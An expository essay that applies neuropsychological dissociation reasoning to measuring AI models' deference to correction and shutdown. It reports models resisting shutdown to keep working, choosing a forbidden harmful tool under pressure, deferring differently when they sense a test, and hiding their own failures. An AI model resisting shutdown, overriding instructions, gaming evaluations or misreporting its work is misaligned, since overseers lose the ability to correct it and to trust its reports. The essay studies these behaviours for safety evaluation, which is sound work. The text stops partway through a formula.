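# Dissociation Logic from Neuropsychology Applied to AI Dispositions

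## What dissociation arguments are and where they come from

Dissociation logic is a way of reasoning that comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes the mind. A neuropsychologist notes which abilities a patient has lost and which the patient has kept, and infers from the pattern what parts a healthy mind must have. Researchers can try the same reasoning on artificial intelligence. Suppose a language model accepts correction from its users in one kind of situation and resists it in another. Training may have given it one general habit of accepting correction, which fails when a task favors resistance strongly enough. Or training may have given it a separate habit for each kind of situation, and only one turned out as the developers intended. The difference matters for repairing the model, because more training in the first situation will probably help in the second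 if a single habit covers both, but may do nothing there if the habits are separate.

Gaps of this kind occur in real systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a line to the prompt that told them to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction. The percentages don't show what inside Grok 4 made it mostly resist under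 one wording and nearly always comply under the other.

### Deference, corrigibility and disposition

Deference means accepting an instruction, a correction or a shutdown from the people entitled to give it, even when this sets back the current task. It is the observable part of corrigibility, the broader property of accepting human correction and not undermining it. Thorstad sets out a fuller definition of corrigibility, given by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system evolves. The shutdown experiment concerns only the first of these requirements.

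A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. It differs from an ability, since a model may be able to stop when told and still tend not to. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when its owner asks, even though it would still rather eat it. The dog's obedience is in how it responds to the request, so a test of deference has to include a request and measure what follows.

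Models acquire such tendencies largely in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, then have it produce its own responses, score them, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores cover a limited set of situations and depend on the response, not on the process inside the model that produced it, so two models can get the same scores in training and behave differently elsewhere.

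### Teuber's second lesion

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who founded MIT's psychology department in 1964 (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), set out the central argument in 1955. He began from the finding that damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), an account of the method's history and logic, separates two questions that Teuber faced. One is whether other regions also contribute to visual discrimination, and the other is whether the temporal lobes also have other functions.

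Karl Lashley's 1930 results on rats gave Teuber reason for caution. Damage to the area striata, a region of the cortex, abolished a rat's habit of telling bright from dark, and damage to any other region did not affect it. But damage to the area striata also abolished the habit of running a maze, as did damage of equal size anywhere else in the cortex. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, from any region, seriously impaired the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%.

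A patient with temporal-lobe damage who fails to tell objects apart by sight but succeeds by touch shows a *single dissociation*, in which one system does well on one task and badly on another. Teuber objected that this "might indicate merely that visual discrimination is more vulnerable to temporal lesions". Both abilities could depend on the temporal lobes, with touch less easily impaired, much as performance on the simple maze survived damage that impaired performance on the complex one.

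Teuber's remedy was to find a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He called the combination of the two cases a *double dissociation*. The second patient's preserved ability is evidence that telling things apart by sight does not depend on the area damaged in that patient. The second patient's lost ability is evidence against the idea that touch is just the easier task and so survives any injury. Together with the first patient's inability to tell things apart by sight, these findings support the conclusion that some part of the brain serves this ability for sight but not for touch. The same reasoning with the patients swapped supports the existence of a part that serves it for touch but not for sight. Teuber called a double dissociation the requirement for "conclusive proof", but later neuropsychologists have used more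 cautious wording.

His definition required the two lesions to be in different places. Cognitive neuropsychology, a research programme that took shape in the 1960s, dropped that condition because its practitioners were more interested in the structure of the mind than in the layout of the brain. In their usage, one patient performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, and another patient does the reverse. From this they infer that the tasks rely on separate components of the mind, wherever those components are in the brain.

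When patients either lose two abilities together or keep both, neuropsychologists call the pattern an *association*. They regard it as weak evidence that the abilities share a component, because two separate components may lie side by side in the brain, where most injuries that damage one will also damage the other.

### Three patients

The case that made the method famous is that of HM, a young man with severe epilepsy. In September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, to a depth of about 8 cm. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that after the operation his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before, but he scored only 67 on a standard memory scale. He learned none of the scale's hard word pairs and did not improve with practice. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not name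 anything he had eaten or remember having eaten at all.

HM's short-term memory had survived. He and the other patients with severe losses could retain a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them. Davies gives HM's digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat back, as six forward and five backward. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Baddeley (2021) recalls that he and Elizabeth Warrington found the same pattern in a group of amnesic patients, whose short-term memory was preserved and long-term memory greatly impaired.

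All of this was consistent with the dominant theory of memory in the 1960s, in which new information first enters a short-term store and then passes into long-term memory. An injury that spares the short-term store but damages a later stage would produce a patient like HM. But the theory ruled out the opposite case, a patient with a severely damaged short-term store who still learned normally.

KF was such a patient. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described a 28-year-old man who had fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could reliably repeat only one spoken digit. He correctly repeated 12 of 20 two-digit strings and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. But his learning was normal. He scored 14.5 on a test of learning word pairs, against an average of 15.72 for healthy people in their twenties. He learned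 a list of ten words in 7 trials, where healthy controls needed 9 on average, and could still recall seven of the words two months later.

Warrington and Shallice put most of their effort into ruling out more ordinary explanations for KF's short digit span. He might have misheard the digits, so they read him long lists of numbers and asked him to tap whenever a particular one came up. He made one error in 80. He might have had trouble speaking, so they let him point to the digits on a card, but he did no better. When they showed him pairs of digits in print, he repeated 19 pairs out of 20, so they placed the fault in his memory for words he heard. Without these checks, his short span would have been little evidence about his memory, particularly since he also had some difficulty with speech and reading.

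Tim Shallice later recalled that when Warrington first suggested to him that KF had lost short-term memory but kept long-term memory, he told her this was theoretically impossible. Baddeley describes two problems that patients like KF posed for the accepted theory. First, information was getting into long-term memory even though the short-term store it supposedly had to pass through barely worked. Second, the theory also said that this store was generally used to hold things in mind for thinking, so these patients should have struggled badly in everyday life, but they did not. The better explanation was that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store for heard words.

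A similar case challenged the accepted view of reading, which was that a reader turns print into sound and then gets from the sound to the meaning, as a listener does. GR was a soldier who had been shot through the left side of his brain in 1944. Some twenty years later, Marshall and Newcombe (1966), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, had him read about two thousand single words aloud. He read "canary" as "parrot" and "liberty" as "freedom", and Davies adds that he read "guilty" as "hangman". "Guilty" and "hangman" are related in meaning but share no sounds. GR can hardly have got from one to the other through sound, so he must have had some other way to get from print to meaning.

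Marshall and Newcombe considered whether GR was just saying whatever came to mind. They pointed out that people who free-associate often produce opposites, which GR never did. He also repeated spoken words without error, so a fault of articulation was unlikely. In 1966 they diagnosed a breakdown late in the reading process, where a reader turns a word's dictionary entry into speech. Davies concludes from the case that reading has a direct route from print to meaning as well as one that runs through sound.

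KF and GR were each substantial evidence even before anyone paired them with an opposite case, because a definite theory had ruled out such patients. HM alone was compatible with both the old theory and its replacement. The value of a single dissociation therefore depends partly on what the rival theories predict, and few theories make such firm predictions about deference.

### What the inference assumes

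The step from injured people to a claim about healthy minds needs some assumptions, and Davies names three.

One assumption behind dissociation arguments is that the mind has *separable components*, each of which makes a somewhat independent contribution to the whole, as the units of a stereo system do. This is usually called modularity. If every part of the mind took part equally in everything, an injury could make a person worse in general, but it would be hard to explain why an injury would remove one ability and leave the others intact.

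Another assumption, called *subtractivity*, is that damage removes or weakens parts of the system and leaves the rest working as before. In the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart's words, damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". This lets a researcher treat KF's remaining abilities as those of a normal system with parts removed or weakened. If his brain had grown a new route to long-term memory after the accident, his learning scores would reflect that route, which healthy people might not have. A patient can work around a lost ability without violating the assumption, as long as the workaround relies on parts that were already there.

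*Universality* is the assumption that everyone has the same cognitive architecture before any brain damage. People may differ in how well a component works, but a missing component counts as an abnormality. Researchers need this assumption whenever they combine evidence from different patients. HM and KF are evidence about a single design for human memory only if both men started with it.

Even if universality holds, averaging patients' scores can mislead. Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that two patients with the same diagnosis may have quite different damage, in which case their average score describes neither of them. This is one reason the field often studies single cases. *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), a reassessment of Caramazza's position, lists four assumptions because it counts separately the claim that damage can affect components selectively. It concludes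 that all four remain defensible. That conclusion applies to human patients, but some artificial networks violate the assumptions.

### From patients to models

To apply the method to a language model, a researcher has to specify what corresponds to the patient, the lesion and the other elements of a neuropsychological study. The natural correspondences are as follows.

| In neuropsychology | With a language model |
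|---|---|
| Patient | A model, or one training run |
| Lesion | A change to the training or to the model's internals |
| Task | A test condition, meaning a class of situations in which someone measures deference |
| Score on the task | The share of trials in which the model defers |
| Healthy controls | The same model without the change |

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a close parallel to GR's case in language models. It studied attention heads, small units that move information from one point in a text to another. Some heads copied text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and others copied whole words by their meaning. With the token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy, much as GR had replaced "canary" with "parrot". With the meaning-copying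 heads switched off, it did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but copied nonsense as well as before. It could still copy ordinary English words with either set switched off, since either route can copy them. Three of the four models behaved this way, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

Both "patients" in the experiment are the same network with different heads switched off, so universality holds by construction, as it cannot for any two human patients. This is not true of models from different companies, or even of two training runs that began from different random weights. GPT-5 and Grok 4 may share no more internal structure than their behaviour requires, so an average over all thirteen models in the shutdown experiment would be open to Caramazza's objection.

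A dissociation argument can also use a temporary impairment. In the early 1970s, Baddeley and Graham Hitch had no access to patients like KF, so they tested undergraduates, who had to repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. If reasoning depended entirely on the short-term store, performance should have collapsed as the load approached digit span. The students took about 50% longer at the heaviest load, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. Steering makes a similar reversible change to a model by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity for the length of a test.

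Retraining is a looser analogue of brain damage. Injury and surgery remove something from the brain, whereas retraining can also add something to a model, such as a new habit. A researcher who finds a gap in a retrained model's deference therefore cannot assume that the gap shows how the original model worked.

On this translation, Grok 4's record in the shutdown experiment is a single dissociation. It deferred in 98% of trials when the instruction put shutdown above everything else, but in only 28% when the prompt merely told it to comply. A double dissociation would also need a model, or another version of Grok 4, that deferred under the weaker instruction and resisted under the stronger one. GPT-5 and o3 do not show this pattern, because they too deferred more once the prompt told them to. Teuber's objection applies until someone finds such a case. The weaker instruction may simply be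 the harder condition for a single mechanism, and neuropsychologists call a gap that arises this way a resource artefact.

Deference also differs from what the earlier studies examined because it is a tendency. HM, KF and GR had lost abilities, and Feucht and colleagues tested abilities too. HM could not remember his lunch however hard he tried, and Scoville and Milner noted that his motivation remained excellent throughout. Grok 4 plainly could let the shutdown happen, since it nearly always did under the strongest instruction. A model that fails to defer may lack a skill, such as recognising that a sentence in the prompt is an order to stop. But it may also have understood the order and followed a learned policy of finishing the task first. Or it may have learned two policies, one deferential and one not, together with a selector that determines which one it acts on. The word *mechanism*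 can refer to any of these, or to the particular set of weights behind them, so anyone who claims that a model has "two mechanisms" for deference has to specify which meaning they intend.

A tendency also has no normal range. Warrington and Shallice could compare KF with 50 healthy people of his age and find him less than one standard deviation below their average. There is no healthy population of language models to show how often a model should defer. Perfect compliance is a doubtful standard because, as Thorstad points out, the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. A model that ignores a stranger's order to stop has not failed a test of deference, since the stranger had no right to give it. The test's designer must therefore decide who is entitled to give the order before counting a refusal as a deficit.

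## Reading a single gap between two test conditions

Suppose the developers have settled who may give the order, and a model then defers in condition A and resists in condition B. At least five explanations fit this result, and an evaluator can only tell them apart with further tests on which their predictions differ.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What further tests should find |
|---|---|
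| One mechanism, under more pressure in B | Deference in B rises as the pressure falls, and deference in A gives way once the pressure there is high enough |
| Separate mechanisms for A and B | More training in A leaves B as it was, and some other version of the model may fail in A but not in B |
| One mechanism that a surface cue switches on | Deference follows the cue from A to B, even if nothing else about B changes |
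| A misread instruction in B | The model cannot say correctly what the instruction in B required, and a plainer wording closes the gap |
| Recognition of A as a test | Deference in A falls once the signs of a test are gone |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The cue that switches deference on may be the same feature that marks A as a test, and a model with separate mechanisms may also face more pressure in B. Evidence for one therefore doesn't rule out the others.

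*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied pressure and a surface cue separately. Each model got a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned the model against the harmful tool by name and described the damage it would do. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages put the model under pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of resources. This is close to a test of deference, because the quick way to finish the task goes against an instruction.

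The four models the researchers examined most closely all chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure rose, though at different rates, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 79%. One mechanism under increasing load would produce a gradual change like this. But renaming the tools also had a large effect. Across the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names made the harm plain and 59.3% of the time when the names sounded harmless. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. An evaluator whose two conditions happened to differ in this way would have found a gap of more than 43 points and might have misidentified its cause.

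Misreading is a less likely explanation of these results. The instructions said that both tools achieved the same end and that the errors came from the system, not from anything the model had done. Sehwag and colleagues also found a stark difference between what models professed to know about safety policies and how they acted. If a model can explain an instruction correctly and still goes against it, it has not misread the instruction.

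It is harder to tell whether a model recognized a test, because an evaluator cannot easily make a test that has no signs of being one. Awareness of evaluation was one of the six kinds of pressure in the study, all of which increased harmful choices. A model's deference can therefore depend on whether it thinks someone is evaluating it, so this explanation is worth checking even when the gap seems to have an obvious cause.

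### One tendency under two pressures

Tim Shallice illustrated the resource artefact with a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this gap doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for the two. Davies explains that damage to a part of the mind reduces the resource available to it, and performance never improves as the resource shrinks. But performance may fall faster on the harder task, so a moderate injury can severely impair performance on that task while barely affecting the easier one.

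The same thing can happen with a tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that must choose whichever of two pots holds more money but slightly prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the preference makes the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system chooses correctly. It fails one test and passes the other even though its preference is the same in both.

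An invented example shows how large a gap one mechanism can produce. Let *d* be the strength of a model's disposition to defer and *k* the pressure against deferring in a particular condition. The probability that the model defers is then

P(defer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d* − *k*)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when strength and pressure are equal. In this example, condition A has no pressure, condition B has a pressure of 4, and condition C has a pressure of 2.

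| Strength *d* | A (*k* = 0) | C (*k* = 2) | B (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% |

At a strength of 3, the model defers 95% of the time in A and 27% of the time in B. An observer could easily conclude that it had learned to defer in one kind of situation and not in the other. At a strength of 6, the same difference in pressure lowers the deferral rate by 12 percentage points instead of 68. Two models can therefore have very different gaps in the same conditions, even though each has a single mechanism.

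The one-mechanism account predicts that as the disposition weakens, deference fails first in B, then in C and last in A. No version of the model should defer more often in B than in C, or more often in C than in A, so a reliable reversal would count against the account. The prediction holds for any rule in which deference rises with the difference between the disposition's strength and the pressure.

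Two percentages from one model are not enough to test the account, because some combination of strength and pressure will fit any pair. For instance, a strength of 3.9 with pressures of 0 and 4.8 fits Grok 4's 98% and 28% in the shutdown experiment. Testing the account requires a third condition or a second version of the model.

A reversal is not decisive evidence of separate mechanisms either. The example assumes that pressure has the same effect on every version, but Sehwag and colleagues found that families of models differed in which kinds of pressure affected them most. If deadlines affect one model more and shortages of money affect another more, one may fail first under deadlines and the other under shortages of money, even though each has only one mechanism for deference. This is less of a problem when an evaluator compares versions of one model. Even then, if deference falls more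 steeply in one condition than in the other as the disposition weakens, the curves can cross, so a single mechanism can sometimes produce a double dissociation.

The formula comes from item response theory, a method for scoring tests in which *d* stands for a person's ability and *k* for the difficulty of a question. More ability always helps, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that too much of a disposition can be as harmful as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a reckless system may take the third and an overcautious one the first. Their own formula therefore multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only within a band of values.

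This matters for deference when some of the orders come from people who have no right to give them. Suppose the model should obey the orders in A but refuse those in B, which come from a stranger and meet a resistance of 4, like the pressure in the example. A model with a strength of 6 responds correctly 99.8% of the time in A but only 12% of the time in B. For a model with a strength of −2, these figures are reversed. If we score correct responses, the two models show opposite gaps, even though both gaps come from a single disposition. If we score how often they obey, both models obey the legitimate orders more than the stranger's, and the order of failure is again fixed. It is therefore safer to record whether the model obeyed and to judge separately whether it should have.

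Another way to test the one-mechanism account is to estimate a model's strength in some conditions and use it to predict the others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for four tendencies, including risk aversion and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push models from six families in either direction, and wrote easy questions so that a lack of ability would not explain the failures. The tendencies they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a follow-up with materials for measuring more tendencies, describes how to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3 with system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation. An evaluator could use such prompts to create weaker and stronger versions of a disposition to defer, then look at the order in which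 they fail.

Good predictions from a single number would not rule out two mechanisms, because one prompt might strengthen both. Poor predictions would be more informative, provided the evaluator had estimated the pressure in each condition well.

### Whether the gap is real

All of this assumes that there is a gap to explain. Traditionally, neuropsychologists identified a single dissociation when a patient scored within the normal range on one task and below it on another. If the normal range ends two standard deviations below the average of healthy people, a patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on the other meets this criterion, although the two scores are practically the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

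Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, observed that researchers had given much more thought to what follows from a dissociation than to how to decide whether one is present. They proposed also requiring that the patient's scores on the two tasks differ significantly from each other. In later versions of the test, the researcher compares the difference between the patient's scores with the differences healthy people show on the same two tasks.

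The simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) tested how often dissociations would be wrongly identified in healthy people and in patients equally impaired on both tasks. The traditional criterion produced high error rates for healthy people and very high rates for the patients. With the additional requirement, the rate was low for healthy people and acceptable for the patients. The traditional criterion does badly with equally impaired patients because measurement error can put their two scores on opposite sides of the cut-off. If a patient's true level on both tasks is exactly at the cut-off and the measurement errors are independent, this will happen half the time.

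The stricter test can change a study's conclusion. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* examined people with a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. Two of them scored within the normal range on every object recognition test, which would have made them good candidates for a dissociation by the traditional criterion. The researchers then asked whether the difference between face and object scores was larger than expected in the general population. They concluded that, overall, the two abilities were associated.

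The test can also estimate how rare a difference is. In *Globally famous, locally recognized*, a study of face recognition in Croatia, one participant did worse at recognising famous faces than at remembering newly learned ones. An estimated 0.03% of people would show a larger difference. The same participant also did worse at matching faces than at remembering them, but about 14% of people would show a larger difference, so only the first result was evidence of a dissociation.

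The gap in an altered language model should be compared with the gap in the original model. If the original defers 95% of the time in A and 60% in B, its gap is 35 points. If the altered model defers 90% of the time in A and 50% in B, its gap is 40 points, most of which was there before the alteration.

Unlike neuropsychologists, evaluators can repeat a test as often as they like. With 100 trials in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between 60% and 50% is about 14 points, so the true difference could well be zero. With 1,000 trials each, the margin is about 4 points. Small samples can also hide a real gap. Robert McIntosh of the University of Edinburgh made this point about patients in a 2021 seminar, listed on World Wide's *statistical power* page, saying that researchers had worked hard to avoid false positives in single cases but had paid far less attention to false negatives.

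### How unusual the gap is

A gap between two scores can be real and still be ordinary. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) explain in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that how unusual a gap is depends on the correlation between the two measures, the degree to which people who do well on one also do well on the other. In their example, Charlie's scores are extreme on both measures, while Fred's are both fairly close to the average. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the more unusual of the two. But if the correlation is 0.90, Fred is more unusual, because his two scores don't go together as expected and Charlie's do.

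When both measures are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is their correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of people will have scores at least two standard deviations apart when *r* is 0, but only about 1 in 2,500 will when *r* is 0.84.

Bates and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between naming objects and naming actions in 157 patients at a hospital in Rome. They counted a patient as strongly dissociated if one score was at least one standard deviation above average and the other at least one below. If the two abilities were unrelated, nine or ten patients should have met this definition, but none did. About 40 should have met a weaker definition, but only five did. For understanding and repeating sentences, where the correlation was only 0.35, 31 of 130 patients met the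 weaker definition, close to the 33 or 34 expected if the abilities were unrelated. A fixed cut-off can therefore miss gaps that are rare for closely related abilities and pick out gaps that are common for loosely related ones.

A correlation may also be low because a test is unreliable. If the same person scores differently from one day to the next, the test's scores will not correlate well with anything, and many of the gaps will be due to chance. Bates and colleagues therefore want researchers to know how reliable each measure is before they interpret a difference.

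Choosing extreme cases makes the problem worse. Even if two measures are unrelated, about 6% of patients will meet the strong definition by chance, half in each direction. A researcher who searches a large enough group will find two patients with opposite profiles, and if the published report includes only those two, they will look like a double dissociation. Bates and colleagues note that many healthy people also have a difference of two standard deviations or more between their best and worst scores on the parts of an intelligence test.

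An evaluator who tests a model in many conditions and reports the largest gap can mistake chance variation for a real difference. Suppose a model's true rate of deference is 60% in each of twenty conditions, and the evaluator runs 50 trials in each. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 26 points on average, by chance alone. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by choosing the two conditions and then measuring them again with new trials.

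To judge how unusual a gap is, the evaluator also needs a suitable comparison group. Bates and colleagues used patients because healthy adults made so few errors on their tests that there was hardly any variation to correlate. Models that nearly always defer in both conditions would be uninformative for the same reason. Models from different companies vary more, but they also differ in too many other ways. The closest equivalent of a group of comparable patients is a set of models that a developer has produced by running the same training procedure several times.

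### The same training, repeated

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained models in this way and found that the models' behaviour could vary enormously. They studied whether a model admits that it has failed to solve a problem, a tendency that differs from deference but that human overseers also rely on. The problems were arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, so the researchers could check every answer exactly. They started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had already taught to report its failures, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on solving the puzzle and not directly on whether the model admitted a failure.

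Across twenty repeats of this training, the share of puzzles that the models solved ranged from 34% to 49%, and the share of failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation across runs was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solutions. The average admission rate hardly changed, from 68% before training to 63% after, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. In twenty runs with another small model, OLMo-2-1B, solutions ranged from 38% to 49% and admissions from 7% to 90%.

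Very small changes produced such differences. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer divided up each batch of calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics of the training. Across six arrangements, the rate of admission ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating the same arrangement exactly produced the same model every time. In another experiment, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in the responses it generated. They did this from eight starting points. In the most extreme case, the final rates of admission ranged from 11% to 88%, though the spread was usually much smaller.

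Feng and colleagues attribute the instability to training that only loosely determines a behaviour. They tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples contained the phrase but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after further training varied from 0% to 90% across runs. When the examples tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of the 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Similarly, if developers trained deference directly in condition A and hardly at all in condition B, it may be stable across runs in A but vary widely in B. The size of the gap would then depend on which run the evaluator tests.

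A surface cue also affected the models' admissions. After a failed attempt, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but they differed in whether they then admitted the failure. Adding the paragraph break that preceded reports in their training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent across runs. Also telling the models that the answer was wrong did not make admissions any more consistent. The researchers caution that the break mattered only in this response format. They also could not determine whether a silent model had missed its mistake or noticed it and said nothing.

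In the Qwen runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate was about 19 points, so two models trained with the same procedure would often differ by 27 points or more. An evaluator who trained one model with a new method and one with the old could mistake such a difference for an effect of the method. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 12 points, and with twenty of each it would be about 6. This variation between runs doesn't affect a gap between two conditions within one model if the evaluator makes a claim only about that model, but a claim about the training procedure requires several runs.

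The evidence for instability of this size comes mainly from small models and artificial puzzles. Larger Qwen models also varied widely in their admissions, but their success at the puzzles varied more too. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large spread. Developers therefore cannot use this study's figures for their own models and have to measure the variation in their own training.

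### The same model, in a new conversation

One finished model can also behave differently from one conversation to the next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act as they say they will. Eleven models answered questionnaires about how they intended to behave in a task, then did the task. The four tasks measured risk-taking, sycophancy (here, going along with the opinion of others), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The experiment had two versions, with the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one with no record of the model's answers. The researchers ran each model through 54 combinations of settings and calculated how well its answers predicted its behaviour across them.

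For sycophancy, the correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and indistinguishable from zero (−0.07) across two. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For implicit bias, it was negative in both versions (−0.59 and −0.66), so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate.

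The researchers then checked whether the answers or the behaviour had changed between the two versions. The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.59, but their sycophantic behaviour in one version did not predict their behaviour in the other at all. For implicit bias, behaviour in the two versions had a correlation of 0.98. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire still in the conversation influenced the models' sycophantic behaviour. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their answers more consistent but did not restore the link between their answers and their behaviour.

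If an evaluator tests conditions A and B one after the other in the same conversation, the text left from the first test may create or hide a gap. Each trial therefore needs a new conversation. Asking the model in advance whether it would accept a correction does not replace the test, and the question may change the result if it stays in the conversation.

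## Testing whether one mechanism could produce a double dissociation

A second version of the model may provide evidence that a gap between conditions in one version does not. Suppose one version defers more in condition A than in condition B, and the other defers more in B than in A. A single mechanism can sometimes produce this pattern, although Teuber would have called it conclusive evidence of separate mechanisms. Whether a single mechanism could explain a given case depends on how the two versions compare in each condition and on what the evaluator assumes about the mechanism.

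### Opposite gaps from one mechanism

Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that the term "double dissociation" covers two patterns, which Davies labels DD1 and DD2. In DD1, patient P scores significantly higher on Task I than on Task II, and patient Q shows the reverse. In DD2, P outscores Q on Task I, and Q outscores P on Task II.

One damaged system can produce DD1. Imagine that a single system performs both tasks and that damage reduces its resource, *r*, from 1 towards 0. The score on Task II falls in proportion to the damage, so it equals *r*. Task I withstands modest damage but collapses under severe damage, and its score is

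Task I = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(*r* − 0.45))).

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (*r* = 1) | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Patient P (*r* = 0.7) | 95% | 70% |
| Patient Q (*r* = 0.2) | 5% | 20% |

P scores 25 points higher on Task I than on Task II, and Q scores 15 points higher on Task II than on Task I. The two patients differ only in how badly the same system is damaged. P outscores Q on both tasks, so Task II is Q's better task only in the sense that Q fails it less badly than Task I.

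Traditionally, each patient's better score must fall within the normal range, which would exclude Q's 20%. But Davies points out that two patients can meet this requirement without differing significantly from each other on both tasks, so a single damaged system could still be responsible. Deference also has no normal range, so an evaluator has to compare the versions of a model directly in each condition.

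### Crossover

A result that fits both DD1 and DD2 is a *crossover*. One version of a model might defer 90% of the time in condition A and 10% in B, while another defers 10% of the time in A and 90% in B.

If more of a resource never makes performance worse on either task, differences in that resource alone cannot produce a crossover, where P outscores Q on Task I but scores lower than Q on Task II. P's higher score on Task I would mean that P has more of the resource, so P could not do worse than Q on Task II. The curves relating performance to the resource can otherwise have any shape.

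The argument also uses only the comparisons between patients. Suppose P scores 95% and 60% on Tasks I and II, and Q scores 80% and 70%. Both do better on Task I, so this is not a double dissociation in the sense of DD1. But P outscores Q on Task I and Q outscores P on Task II, which rules out a single resource just as firmly. An evaluator can therefore use the argument even when one test condition is harder than the other for every version of the model.

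Ruling out a single resource doesn't establish that each task has its own system. Davies describes several other possibilities. The tasks may share most of their components, with one or two specific to each, or they may use the same two components in different proportions, so that partial damage to one component mainly impairs Task I and partial damage to the other mainly impairs Task II.

Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation without separate components. One person has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. Their scores cross over, but the visual field is continuous, so it would make little sense to speak of one system for 9 degrees and another for 15.

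Deference could be patchy in a similar way. A model might learn to accept correction through many examples, some about trivial matters and some about serious ones. Retraining could then weaken the habit for trivial matters in one version of the model and for serious matters in another. The two versions would show a double dissociation even if the original model had no separate mechanisms for trivial and serious corrections.

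### One variable with opposite effects

The argument from crossover assumes that the resource helps on both tasks. This assumption is reasonable for abilities, since it is hard to see how a better memory could make someone worse at remembering, but it is much more doubtful for dispositions.

Imagine a model that is preparing a set of accounts. In condition A, the user points out that the model has opened last year's file and tells it to switch to this year's. Accepting the correction helps the model finish the job. In condition B, the user tells it to stop and leave the accounts incomplete. Let *w* be the weight that the model gives to finishing its task, and suppose that

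P(defer in A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* − 2.2)) and

P(defer in B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.2 − *w*)).

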